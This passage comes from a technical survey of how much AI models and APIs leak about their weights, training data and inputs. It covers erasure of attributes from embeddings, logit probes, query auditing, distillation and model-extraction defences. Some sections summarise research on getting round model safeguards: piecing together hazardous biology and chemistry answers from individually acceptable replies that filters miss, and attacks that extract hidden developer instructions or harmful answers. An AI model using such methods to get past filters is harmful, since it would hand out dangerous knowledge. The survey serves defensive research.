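| Scramble the program | No proof of security, and skilled attackers may undo it |
| Run the model in trusted hardware | Customers need suitable processors, and the owner must trust their manufacturer |
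| Encrypt the weights and compute on them in encrypted form | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as slow |

If the weights are encrypted, the answer is encrypted too, and the owner decrypts it only if the customer has a valid token. The owner therefore has to take part in every answer, much as it would with an API.

Cheng and colleagues state that, even with a flawless check, no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an unbounded adversary who can get permission as often as it likes. For example, if a model answers yes or no to loan applications with 20 yes-or-no fields, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applications. A customer who gets permission for every one of them can record the answers in a table and then use the table without any tokens.

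The table copies the model's function but not its weights. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so no real customer could complete the table. But a customer may not need to, because a new model trained on some of the answers can often predict the rest. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that the owner must limit the number of tokens. They also state that indistinguishability obfuscation would make a secure scheme possible, but even such a scheme couldn't protect a model so simple that a customer could learn it from a few permitted answers.

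The version they built, OML 1.0, tries to detect unauthorised use rather than prevent it. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give secret responses to certain secret prompts. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret prompts to the hosts' public services. If a host gives the secret response but hasn't reported the query, it loses its deposit. A host that hides 5% of its queries would have a 99.4% chance of being caught by 100 such tests.

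In experiments, a model with about 7 billion parameters could learn responses to around 1,000 secret prompts with almost no loss of accuracy. When hosts fine-tuned such models, the models typically kept at least half of those responses. The scheme helps owners get paid but doesn't hide the weights.

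## Does protection survive arbitrary computation on the outputs?

An adversary can run any computation on the answers it has collected, such as averaging them or training neural networks on them, and it can keep them until it has a faster computer. A guarantee survives all of this if it covers every function of the adversary's view. If it covers only some functions, such as linear ones, a single multiplication may break it.

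### Computation can't add information

Let g be any computation on the view that consults neither the model nor R. It may use random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to R. The data-processing inequality is

I(R; g(View)) ≤ I(R; View)

where I is mutual information, the measure of leakage in bits. An answer that leaks 0.278 bits about the bank's share, as in the loan example, will never yield 0.279 bits, whatever program an outsider runs on it.

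The post-processing theorem gives the same assurance for guarantees that limit how far the odds can move, such as Pufferfish and differential privacy. Let T be any set of results that the computation might produce, and let B be the set of views that lead to a result in T. For a computation without random numbers, the result lands in T exactly when the view lands in B, so

Pr[g(View) ∈ T | sᵢ] = Pr[View ∈ B | sᵢ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[View ∈ B | sⱼ] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(View) ∈ T | sⱼ] + δ

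The middle step is the original guarantee, which holds for every set of views, including B, however complicated g is. If g uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each draw and therefore on average.

For the noisy loan score with ε = 1, for example, the 73.1% limit on an outsider's belief holds even if the outsider feeds the published score to a neural network. The limit doesn't cover sending the model another prompt, because that produces a new output.

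### A secret that linear predictors miss

Suppose the company publishes two results for a new model, X₁ for mortgage questions and X₂ for car-loan questions. Each is +1 if the model beat its predecessor and −1 if it didn't. The two results are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. R is +1 if the bank's share is large and −1 if it is small. In this artificial example, R always equals the product of X₁ and X₂.

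| X₁ | X₂ | R = X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Either result alone leaves R at 50–50. A linear predictor, which estimates R as a + bX₁ + cX₂, gains nothing from having both, because its average squared error, 1 + a² + b² + c², is smallest when a, b and c are all zero. But multiplying the two results gives R exactly, so the pair leaks one bit.

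This failure of linear predictors depends on how we score them. If we apply a nonlinear threshold to the linear sum X₁ + X₂, guessing "large" only when it is above 1, we are right in three of the four cases.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a similar example in which an ordinary classifier recovers such a secret. The classifier computes a linear score for each of four classes, X₁ + X₂, X₁ − X₂, −X₁ + X₂ and −X₁ − X₂, and picks the class with the highest score. For the results (−1, −1), the fourth score is 2 and the others are −2, 0 and 0. The chosen class shows which row of the table applies, and so reveals R. A language model's final layer works in much the same way, computing linear scores and then favouring the highest. Protecting the model's hidden vectors against linear predictors therefore doesn't ensure that its choice of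 tokens won't reveal the secret.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier with only two classes can't leak the secret in this way. But they assume that the vectors withstand linear predictors with a threshold, and the pair (X₁, X₂) doesn't.

### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an unbounded adversary could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a chosen class of predictors, V, can extract. They define usable information as

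I_V(View → R) = H_V(R) − H_V(R | View)

Each predictor q in V assigns probabilities to the possible values of R. H_V(R | View) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(R | View) that any predictor in V can achieve, so it is small if some predictor assigns high probability to the correct value of R. H_V(R) is the lowest average for predictors that ignore the view. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

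In the product example, the pair contains 0 bits of usable information for predictors that turn a linear score into a probability, and 1 bit for predictors that can also multiply.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. If the company published X₁X₂ as a third number, the usable information for linear predictors would rise from 0 bits to 1, even though anyone could already calculate the product. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a step creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Decrypting a message does the same, as does a neural network that turns pixels into features.

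A defence that works against one class of predictors may therefore fail against another. Xu and colleagues tested this on methods that train one network to produce features that hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a second network trained to recover it. On three datasets, the methods worked well against the type of network used in training but failed against other types.

### Erasing an attribute from a vector

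Concept erasure methods edit embeddings, the vectors a model computes from a text or image, so that predictors can't recover a chosen attribute. The attribute usually belongs to the text or image, not the model, but the same mathematics would apply to vectors that reveal a property of a model.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact guarantee against linear predictors. For a vector X and an attribute Z, it proves that three conditions are equivalent:

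- X has the same average for every value of Z.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.
- No linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

Squared error and the log loss in the definition of usable information are both convex. A threshold could get three out of four cases right in the product example because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

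The first condition implies the third by Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, replacing every vector with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. If the groups share the same average, the predictor makes the same prediction for every replaced vector, so some constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor.

LEACE meets these conditions by changing each vector x to

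r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with Z, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among linear edits that satisfy the guarantee, this one changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

Suppose each model has a vector with two uncorrelated coordinates, and the bank's share is equally likely to be large or small. The first coordinate averages 1 for models with a large share and −1 for models with a small one. The second is randomly +1 or −1 if the share is large, and always 0 if it is small. LEACE sets the first coordinate to 0 for every model. It leaves the second unchanged because that coordinate already averages 0 in both groups. An outsider can square the second coordinate to learn whether the share is large.

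### What nonlinear predictors recover

Erased embeddings of real images leak in the same way. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove attributes from embeddings of celebrity photographs, with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. They measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

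| Predictor | Photographs | Average AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Those used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | New | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The test in the first row is a common way to audit erasure, but LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to score exactly 0.5 on it. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the erasure works on new photographs or against other predictors.

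A second experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. In its hypothetical scenario, the hospital wants to share embeddings that help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict whether there was a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

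After LEACE, the best attack on the embeddings of one model scored 0.804. When He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still scored 0.771, so the embeddings reveal more than the diagnosis does.

They prove that no edit can fully solve this problem for linear predictors when the task and the secret are correlated. Because of that correlation, embeddings that reveal the diagnosis also reveal something about tubes. An eraser that makes tubes linearly unpredictable overall must offset this by creating an opposite difference between patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis, unless it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis.

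LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear predictor of the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removes the linear signal within each diagnosis, but not what the diagnosis itself reveals, reduced it only to 0.865. The leak among patients with the same diagnosis was almost unchanged, at 0.767.

One defence made the leak worse by subtracting from each embedding an amount that depends on whether the patient had a tube. Within each diagnosis, this raised the AUROC of a neural-network attack by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unprotected embeddings. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the defence uses each patient's secret and can add information about it to the release.

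Some researchers have built erasers that also target nonlinear predictors. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps only some of an embedding's dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that earlier methods of this kind left it unclear whether the attribute was gone or merely harder to find. Their method trains a network to make the embedding statistically independent of the attribute while keeping everything else. If it achieved exact independence, no computation on the embedding could recover the attribute, by the data-processing inequality.

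Training can't guarantee that protection survives arbitrary computation on the outputs, so the researchers also had to test the result with predictors. On short biographies, predictors of gender were right about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while predictors of profession were right about 74% of the time. With two versions of the strongest earlier method, at the same level of gender leakage, predictors of profession were right 56% and 61% of the time.

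### Models learn more than their task requires

Attributes are hard to remove partly because models learn many things they weren't trained to learn, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. A model trained only to classify faces as male or female also learned to recognise individual people and races, including races absent from its training data. An adversary could repurpose such a model for a different task without the original training data. Censoring the unwanted attributes did not prevent overlearning for some tasks.

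Models that have supposedly forgotten something can show the same pattern. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven methods for making an image classifier forget one class of images. Several reduced the model's accuracy on that class to zero, but a single linear layer trained on the model's internal features could still recognise the class. The test requires access to those features, so it applies more to released copies of a model than to APIs.

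However, successful recovery doesn't prove that a model remembers the deleted data. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that linear probes (simple predictors trained on a model's internal features) had recovery scores of 78.0% to 83.3% even on models retrained without the deleted data, which are the usual standard for successful forgetting. Overlearning could explain this, since features learned for other purposes may also separate the deleted images.

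### What a model's scores reveal about an image

Information that a model doesn't need for its answer can also reach its output. In an Apple study, Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, three models that accept images. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. Some images were artificial scenes of three to ten coloured shapes, and others were everyday photographs. The researchers also made copies with noise or blur.

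They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image from four sources:

- the model's hidden states, using whichever layer worked best
- the logits for "Yes" and "No"
- the logits for a larger, fixed set of tokens
- the 20 highest logits for each reply, as some commercial APIs provide

In the last case, they replaced every missing logit with the lowest visible one. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

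| Fact about the image | Guessing | Hidden states | "Yes" and "No" | About 165 to 530 tokens | Top 20 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 78–85% | 14% | 78–85% | 36–56% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 83–89% | 55–56% | 77–84% | 66–71% |
| Type of noise or blur | 33% | 100% | 37–51% | 99–100% | 81–88% |
| Whether a photograph shows a person | 50% | 93–94% | 50% | 90–92% | 58–62% |

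The logits for "Yes" and "No" revealed little about the object's colour or size, but a few hundred logits revealed nearly as much as the hidden states. Some questions named the object's colour or size, which made those attributes easier to recover, but the probes also recovered attributes that weren't mentioned, with somewhat lower accuracy. None of the questions in the last row was about people.

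The probes could also estimate how many other objects were in an artificial scene. A baseline guess was off by 2.0 objects on average. Probes on the hidden states were off by 0.60 to 0.73, and probes on the top 20 logits by 1.50 to 1.59.

The near-complete recovery in the fifth column requires the scores of the same few hundred tokens for every reply. An API limited to the top 20 doesn't provide these, but vLLM, a popular program for running open models, can return any number of logits. Even with only the top 20, probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries.

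The study also tested estimates, made from each layer, of the model's final logits for "Yes" and "No". An API doesn't show these estimates, but other researchers had used similar ones to extract facts that a model was told to keep secret. Linear probes on the study's estimates identified the object's colour 62% to 68% of the time. Probes on an equal number of ordinary final logits (about 66 to 82) identified it 75% to 85% of the time.

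All of this information concerns the user's image, not the model or its training data. The user already has the image, so the risk is that someone who doesn't have it obtains the scores. Returning only the word "Yes" or "No" would reveal at most one bit about the image, whatever anyone computes from it. The accuracies for longer lists of scores are not upper limits, because nearly all the probes were linear and a better predictor might recover more.

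### Secrets that only an infeasible computation can recover

Encryption relies on the gap between what a view contains and what anyone can feasibly extract. Suppose the company publishes an encrypted record of whether the bank's share is large, so that a regulator with the key can read it later. RSA, a widely used method, turns a message m into the ciphertext

c = mᵉ mod n

where e and n are public, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor n can calculate the decryption key.

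In a toy version with n = 33 and e = 3, the company encodes "large" as 4 and "small" as 5. The ciphertexts are 4³ mod 33 = 31 and 5³ mod 33 = 26. This scheme is unsafe even if n is enormous, because an outsider can encrypt both messages and see which result matches the company's ciphertext. Practical systems combine the message with fresh random digits before encrypting it, so each message has a vast number of possible ciphertexts.

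An adversary with unlimited computing power could factor n and read the record, so the ciphertext and the public key together contain the full bit about R. An efficient adversary should learn essentially nothing if the system's cryptographic assumptions hold. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted text can have as much mutual information with a secret as the original text does, but almost no usable information about it.

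This guarantee, like one against linear predictors, covers only a restricted class of computations, but it survives any efficient post-processing. If an efficient program could turn the ciphertexts into something that an efficient test could tell apart, then running the program followed by the test would be an efficient way to tell the ciphertexts themselves apart, which the guarantee rules out. A guarantee against linear predictors may not survive post-processing, because multiplying two numbers and then applying a linear predictor is not a linear computation.

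An adversary can also store a ciphertext and decrypt it later. Some encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which no one knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could do it. If an answer is statistically independent of R, no amount of computation can extract information about R from it.

### What a failed attack shows

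A successful attack proves that the view leaks at least as much as the attack extracted. If R is equally likely to be yes or no, and a predictor is right 80% of the time for each value, the view contains at least 0.278 bits about R. A predictor that is right half the time gives only a lower bound of 0 bits, which holds for any view, and no upper bound. In the product example, the best linear predictor extracts nothing even though the view determines R completely.

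Trying more attacks doesn't show that every attack would fail. A view of just 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes-or-no guess to each value, and each way is a different attack. A provider that ran a billion attacks would have tested almost none of these.

An attack may also fail because it was poorly trained. A neural network can in principle do anything a linear probe can, but in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* the network recovered slightly less than the probe for one forgetting method (87.1% compared with 88.1%). It recovered more than the probe for retrained models. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), which studies what models forget as they learn new tasks, found that a three-layer network usually did slightly worse than a linear map at restoring lost information. The paper leaves open whether more expressive networks could recover more.

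If the view is small, a provider can calculate the probability of each possible view under each value of R instead of running attacks. This covers every function of the view at once, but it is rarely practical for thousands of logits, because mutual information is very hard to estimate from samples of such large outputs. Usable information is easier to estimate. For classes of predictors that aren't too complex, Xu and colleagues prove a margin of error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With enough data, a provider could justify a claim such as "no linear predictor in this class extracts more than 0.01 bits". This is stronger than showing that one probe failed, but it doesn't cover an adversary who multiplies two outputs together.

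## What do many permitted answers and refusals reveal together?

Two answers can each be independent of R and still determine it together. Let R be 1 if the bank's share of the training data is large and 0 if it is small. The company's first answer is a bit, *a*, chosen by tossing a fair coin. Its second answer is *a* XOR R, which is 0 if *a* and R are equal and 1 if they differ.

| R | First answer: a | Second answer: a XOR R |
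|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with the earlier mortgage and car-loan results, each answer alone reveals nothing about R, but the two together determine it. The share is small if the answers match and large if they differ.

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the leak comes from. If A₁ and A₂ are the two answers,

I(R; A₁, A₂) = I(R; A₁) + I(R; A₂ | A₁) = 0 + 1

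A provider needs to measure how much the second answer reveals to someone who already has the first. If it checks each answer separately, it calculates I(R; A₂), which is zero.

Checking every pair of answers isn't enough either. Suppose the first two answers are coin tosses, a and b, and the third is a XOR b XOR R. Any two of the answers are independent of R, but all three determine it. The same construction works with any number of answers, so the provider has to consider everything it has already told a customer and any other customers who might share their answers. Noise can limit how quickly leaks add up, but a provider that wants to give exact answers must decide which questions to refuse.

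### When a refusal is an answer

Suppose a customer asks a company whether its model has more than a trillion parameters. The company would rather not confirm this, so it declines to comment if the answer is yes and says "no" otherwise. A customer who knows this policy can treat a refusal as a yes. Keeping the policy secret may not help, because the customer can guess it if the company answers the same question about its smaller models.

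To hide whether its model exceeds a trillion parameters, the company has to refuse the question regardless of the true answer. Database researchers have developed this idea into a method called controlled query evaluation. The system keeps a log of what each user already knows, including earlier answers. It refuses a yes-or-no question if either possible answer, combined with the log, would reveal a secret. The refusal depends only on the question and the log, so it gives the user no new information.

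A company can also lie instead of refusing, but it has to plan its lies. Suppose two banks supplied records, and the company wants to keep each bank's involvement secret. A customer asks whether at least one of the two banks supplied records. The company truthfully says "yes", because that doesn't reveal which one. The customer then asks about the first bank, and the company lies and says "no". The customer can now conclude that the second bank supplied records.

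The company could have avoided this by answering the first question with a lie. In general, a system that can lie but not refuse must also protect the statement that at least one of its secrets is true. A system that can do both could answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second, because either reply to the second would expose one of the banks.

Lying keeps the conversation going, but it gives honest customers false information and rules out attaching proofs to the answers.

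### Refusals that depend only on what the customer knows

Questions with numerical answers have the same problem. Suppose banks A, B and C supplied records, and the company will publish the largest contribution in any group of banks but not any single bank's contribution. A customer asks for the largest contribution among all three and learns that it is 9 million records. The customer then asks for the largest from A and B.

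| True answer for A and B | What the customer could conclude |
|---|---|
| 9 million | C supplied at most 9 million |
| 7 million | C supplied exactly 9 million |

If the company looks up the true answer and refuses only when that answer would expose C, the refusal itself exposes C. The customer can conclude that A and B each supplied fewer than 9 million records, so C must have supplied 9 million.

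The company can avoid this by deciding whether to answer before it looks up the answer. It considers every answer consistent with what the customer already knows, and refuses if any of them would expose a bank. Here it would refuse even if the true answer were the harmless 9 million. Researchers call this simulatable auditing, because a simulator given only the earlier questions and answers could produce the same refusals. As a result, the company refuses many questions it could have answered safely.

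Such a rule also depends on what "reveal" means. Benedikt and colleagues say that published answers determine a secret if any two databases that give the same answers also have the same value for the secret. The two maximums in our example don't determine C's contribution in this sense, because they expose it only when C is the largest. Benedikt and colleagues therefore call it too weak to require only that the answers don't determine the secret, since this guarantees only that the secret stays hidden for some possible database. A stricter rule requires it to stay hidden for all of them.

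Even the stricter rule only stops the customer from being certain. If the customer initially considered each bank equally likely to be the largest supplier, then after the first answer it would already see at least a one in three chance that C supplied exactly 9 million records.

### Limiting what a customer believes

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes Angerona, a system that limits how confident a user can become about a secret. The database owner sets a threshold for each secret, such as "this user's belief that Carl has cancer must stay below 50%". Angerona updates its estimate of the user's beliefs after every answer.

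Their example is a medical database with three patients: Carl, his mother Alice and his father Bob. Everyone has a baseline 5% chance of lung cancer. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Carl and Bob smoke, but Alice doesn't.

| What a researcher knows | Probability that Carl has cancer |
|---|---|
| Who smokes and who Carl's parents are | 35.25% |
| Also that Alice has cancer | 49.5% |
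| Also that Bob has cancer | 60% |

The researcher can pass the 50% threshold without asking about Carl. Angerona would prevent this. Suppose that Carl's diagnosis is the only secret. A question about Alice is safe, because the probability for Carl would be 49.5% after a "yes" and 34.5% after a "no". If she has cancer, Angerona then refuses to answer the question about Bob, because a "yes" would raise the probability to 60%. It refuses even if Bob is healthy, when a truthful "no" would lower the probability to 45%, so the researcher can't infer anything from the refusal.

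Guarnieri and colleagues prove that if a user's belief in a secret starts below its threshold, no series of questions to Angerona can raise it to the threshold or above. They also prove that Angerona answers every question for which no possible answer would break the rule.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- Angerona must know what each user believes at the start. Guarnieri and colleagues say that it could be extended to cover a finite list of possible beliefs, but not infinitely many.
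- The database must not change.
- Users must not share answers. A second researcher could ask about Bob first and get an answer, because either reply would keep the probability for Carl below 50%. If both parents have cancer, the two researchers could combine their answers and reach 60%.

A threshold also permits large changes in belief below it. In the example, Angerona allows an answer that raises the researcher's belief from 35.25% to 49.5%. A threshold can't protect a secret from a user whose belief already exceeds it. A researcher who starts out 95% sure that Alice is healthy is above a 50% threshold before asking anything.

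In general, calculating the probabilities can take far too long. Angerona has a fast method for databases in which the dependencies form no loops, if the questions and secrets concern single facts, such as whether Alice has cancer. In tests with up to 100,000 patients and 100 secrets, it checked each question in under 300 milliseconds, after a setup of up to two and a half minutes.

A model provider could use a system like this for a list of yes-or-no facts about its model. It would be much harder to use for an API that accepts any prompt, because the provider would have to calculate how likely each possible reply is for every model the customer thinks might be behind the API.

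### Acceptable answers from a language model

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies how someone can learn something forbidden from a language model by combining several answers that are each acceptable. Filters can miss this because they usually judge one message at a time. The paper is about harmful knowledge that a model might give its users, not properties of the model itself.

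They define leakage over a whole series of answers. Let A be the set of conclusions that the provider wants to keep from the user. If p(a) is the user's belief in conclusion a before the conversation and p(a | h) is the belief after a series h of questions and answers, the leakage is the average, over the answers the model might give, of

Σ p(a | h) log [p(a | h) / p(a)]

where the sum runs over the conclusions in A.

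The definition weights each change by the final belief. A rise from 10% to 90% in a user's belief in a forbidden conclusion contributes 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it contributes only about 0.03 bits, since the user still thinks the conclusion is almost certainly wrong.

Mutual information would include every conclusion, even harmless ones. In the earlier loan example, an outsider's belief that the bank's share is large moves from 50% to either 80% or 20%. If "large" is the only forbidden conclusion, the leakage is

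½ × 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + ½ × 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.139 bits

This is half the mutual information of 0.278 bits. The other half comes from what the outsider learns about the share being small.

A provider that limits each answer to a leakage of ε can't assume that k answers leak at most kε. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound of kε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is known. This extra term is zero if the answers are independent given the secret. In the XOR example, ε is zero and all the leakage comes from the extra term, because anyone who knows R can calculate the second answer from the first.

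To keep each answer within its limit, they propose randomised response. For every prompt, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability t and a safe reply, such as an empty one, the rest of the time. The formula for t is

t = ε ÷ (the most that any single unprotected answer could leak)

or 1 if that is smaller. The refusals are uninformative because they depend on chance and not on the answer.

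Suppose an unprotected answer could leak at most 0.5 bits and the provider wants ten answers to leak at most 0.1 bits in total. If the extra term is zero, each answer may leak 0.01 bits, so t is 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2%. Honest customers then get a real answer to one prompt in 50. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's expected usefulness falls to exactly this fraction, assuming the safe replies are worthless. With the same total limit for 1,000 answers, the provider could give a real answer to only one prompt in 5,000.

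The limit also holds only on average. A customer who asks the most revealing question ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one real answer and learning everything it reveals.

Randomised response is more an illustration than a practical defence. To choose t, the provider would have to know the most revealing question anyone could ask, for every set of beliefs it wants to guard against. Glukhov and colleagues prove a looser limit for other defences of this type. Under that limit, a model can stay useful if what honest users want to know has little to do with the forbidden knowledge.

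Experiments with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry also measured the leakage. A smaller model queried a larger one, protected by filters, to learn the answers. In all four comparisons, it learned more on average from a series of acceptable answers than from a common jailbreak meant to make the larger model answer the forbidden question directly, though one of the differences could have been due to chance.

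### How many questions does an attacker need?

If each answer leaks only a little, an attacker needs many of them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this idea to turn leakage into a minimum number of questions. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values, and each answer leaks at most I bits about it. To guess the secret with an error rate of at most ε, the attacker needs at least N questions, where

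N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] ÷ I

The numerator comes from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum for how much information a reliable guess requires. For a secret with about a million possible values (K = 2²⁰) and an error rate of 10%, the numerator is 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits. The attacker needs at least 34 questions if each answer leaks 0.5 bits, and at least 340 if each leaks 0.05.

The bound assumes that each reply uses fresh randomness. In the XOR example, both answers use the same coin toss, so each leaks 0 bits on its own, but together they leak 1 bit.

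Kaneko and Baldwin simplify the bound to log₂(1/ε) ÷ I and also apply it to yes-or-no secrets, but this version isn't always correct. If a secret is equally likely to be yes or no and a single exact reply reveals it, I is 1 bit and one question is enough, but the simplified formula would give a minimum of about ten for an error rate of 0.1%.

The experiments are still useful. They covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Llama 4, and three kinds of attack. The attackers tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, get harmful answers, or recover texts that researchers had made the model forget. The number of questions they needed depended heavily on what the API returned.

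| What the attacker sees | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 1,000 |
| Answers and logits | 100 |
| Answers and the model's full reasoning | A few dozen |

Showing the logits or the reasoning added about half a bit of leakage per question. Doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of questions needed by attackers who chose each question after seeing the earlier replies. On a graph of questions against leakage with logarithmic scales, exact halving would give a slope of −1, and the measured slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03. Extra leakage made little difference to attackers who used questions prepared in advance, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. These attackers didn't use the logits even when the API returned them.

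These results don't directly test the bound for a secret with many values. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much each reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, rather than about the hidden text. They also estimated the leakage with trained neural networks, which can miss information that a better predictor would find.

The experiments also varied how randomly the models chose their words. When word choice was less random, replies leaked less and attackers needed more questions. This is consistent with the earlier finding that noise protects secrets, because noise hides a statistic by changing it, whereas random word choice gives an attacker different samples of what the model might say. If the model always gave the same reply to a prompt, asking again would reveal nothing new.

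A provider could use these numbers to limit how many questions each customer can ask. A cap of 100 would stop a typical attacker who works alone and sees only answers, but not one who sees the full reasoning.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone trains a second model, the student, on the first model's answers. The methods for refusing questions don't help much against this, because the secret is the first model's function from questions to answers, and every permitted answer reveals part of it.

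A loan model like the one described earlier might take 20 yes-or-no fields but return a score, which is a fixed number plus a weight for every "yes". A customer needs only 21 scores to predict the score of every possible application. An application with 20 "no" answers reveals the fixed number, and 20 more applications, each with a "yes" in a different field, reveal the weights. Returning only "approve" or "reject" would slow the customer down, because each reply would convey at most one bit.

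A language model is far more complicated, and a student usually learns to imitate it only approximately. But the imitation may be good enough to compete with the original, and its owner can query it without limit. By the data-processing inequality, the student can't reveal more about the bank's share than the answers it learned from, however often its owner queries it. A cap on queries to the original therefore protects the training data to some extent even after someone has made a copy.

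Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers have to decide whether to show it. The reasoning is valuable to someone training a student model because it teaches more than the final answer alone. Kaneko and Baldwin measured attacks other than distillation, but their results give providers another reason to hide the reasoning. Hiding it makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer. The token counts mentioned earlier also still reveal how long the reasoning was.

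### Can a provider recognise copying from the questions?

A provider could try to detect customers who are copying its model, for example by looking for unusual patterns in their prompts. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, examines defences that analyse only the distribution of a customer's queries. A good defence of this kind should meet two conditions:

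- Completeness: honest customers can use the model freely.
- Soundness: the defence catches customers who are trying to copy the model and stops them.

Karchmer proves that, if a certain mathematical problem is hard, no efficient defence of this kind can meet both conditions for every model that a small decision tree can compute. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions, like the earlier loan flowchart, and "small" means that its size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

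The hard problem is learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits, such as 101, and publishes random strings of the same length. They label each string "odd" or "even" according to how many 1s it has in the places where the secret also has a 1. The string 111 has two such 1s, so its label is "even". Simple algebra recovers the secret if the labels are correct, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover a long secret if a fixed fraction of them is wrong. The theorem assumes that the problem stays hard even for algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time.

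The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which considers someone who wants to learn a function by asking questions while an untrusted party watches. The learner tries to keep the watcher from finding out anything about the function or about what the learner is trying to do. In model copying, the watcher is the provider, which already knows the function, so the customer tries to hide only their intentions.

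The copier chooses questions that serve its purpose but that, by assumption, no efficient test can distinguish from an honest customer's. A complete defence must let honest customers through. If it is also efficient, it must let the copier through too, because otherwise it would be such a test.

This matters for decision trees because researchers know how to learn small ones efficiently by asking chosen questions, but not from random examples alone. Under the assumption, a copier can get the benefit of chosen questions while appearing to ask random ones, so allowing only questions that look random would not keep a provider safe.

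The theorem covers decision trees, not neural networks, so it doesn't show that anyone can copy a language model undetected. Real customers' questions may also be harder to imitate than those the theorem assumes. Karchmer extends the attack to a wider range of honest behaviour, but only for models that depend on very few of their inputs, and the inputs in honest questions must be independent of one another. Real loan applications don't meet that second condition, because income and age are correlated.

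The theorem also doesn't rule out defences that do more than inspect the questions. A provider can verify customers' identities, charge more for each answer, limit the total number of answers or alter the answers. A defence with unlimited computing power might also recognise the copier's questions. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) studies ways to hide a learner's intentions without relying on computationally hard problems, but leaves open what they would mean for copying models.

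Karchmer's paper also shows that inspecting questions can provably prevent copying if the defence limits everyone to the kind of questions honest customers ask and the model's function is hard to learn from those questions. The provider would need evidence that its own model is hard to learn from them. Such evidence is hard to get for a language model, since successful distillation would show that a student model can learn a great deal from honest-looking questions.
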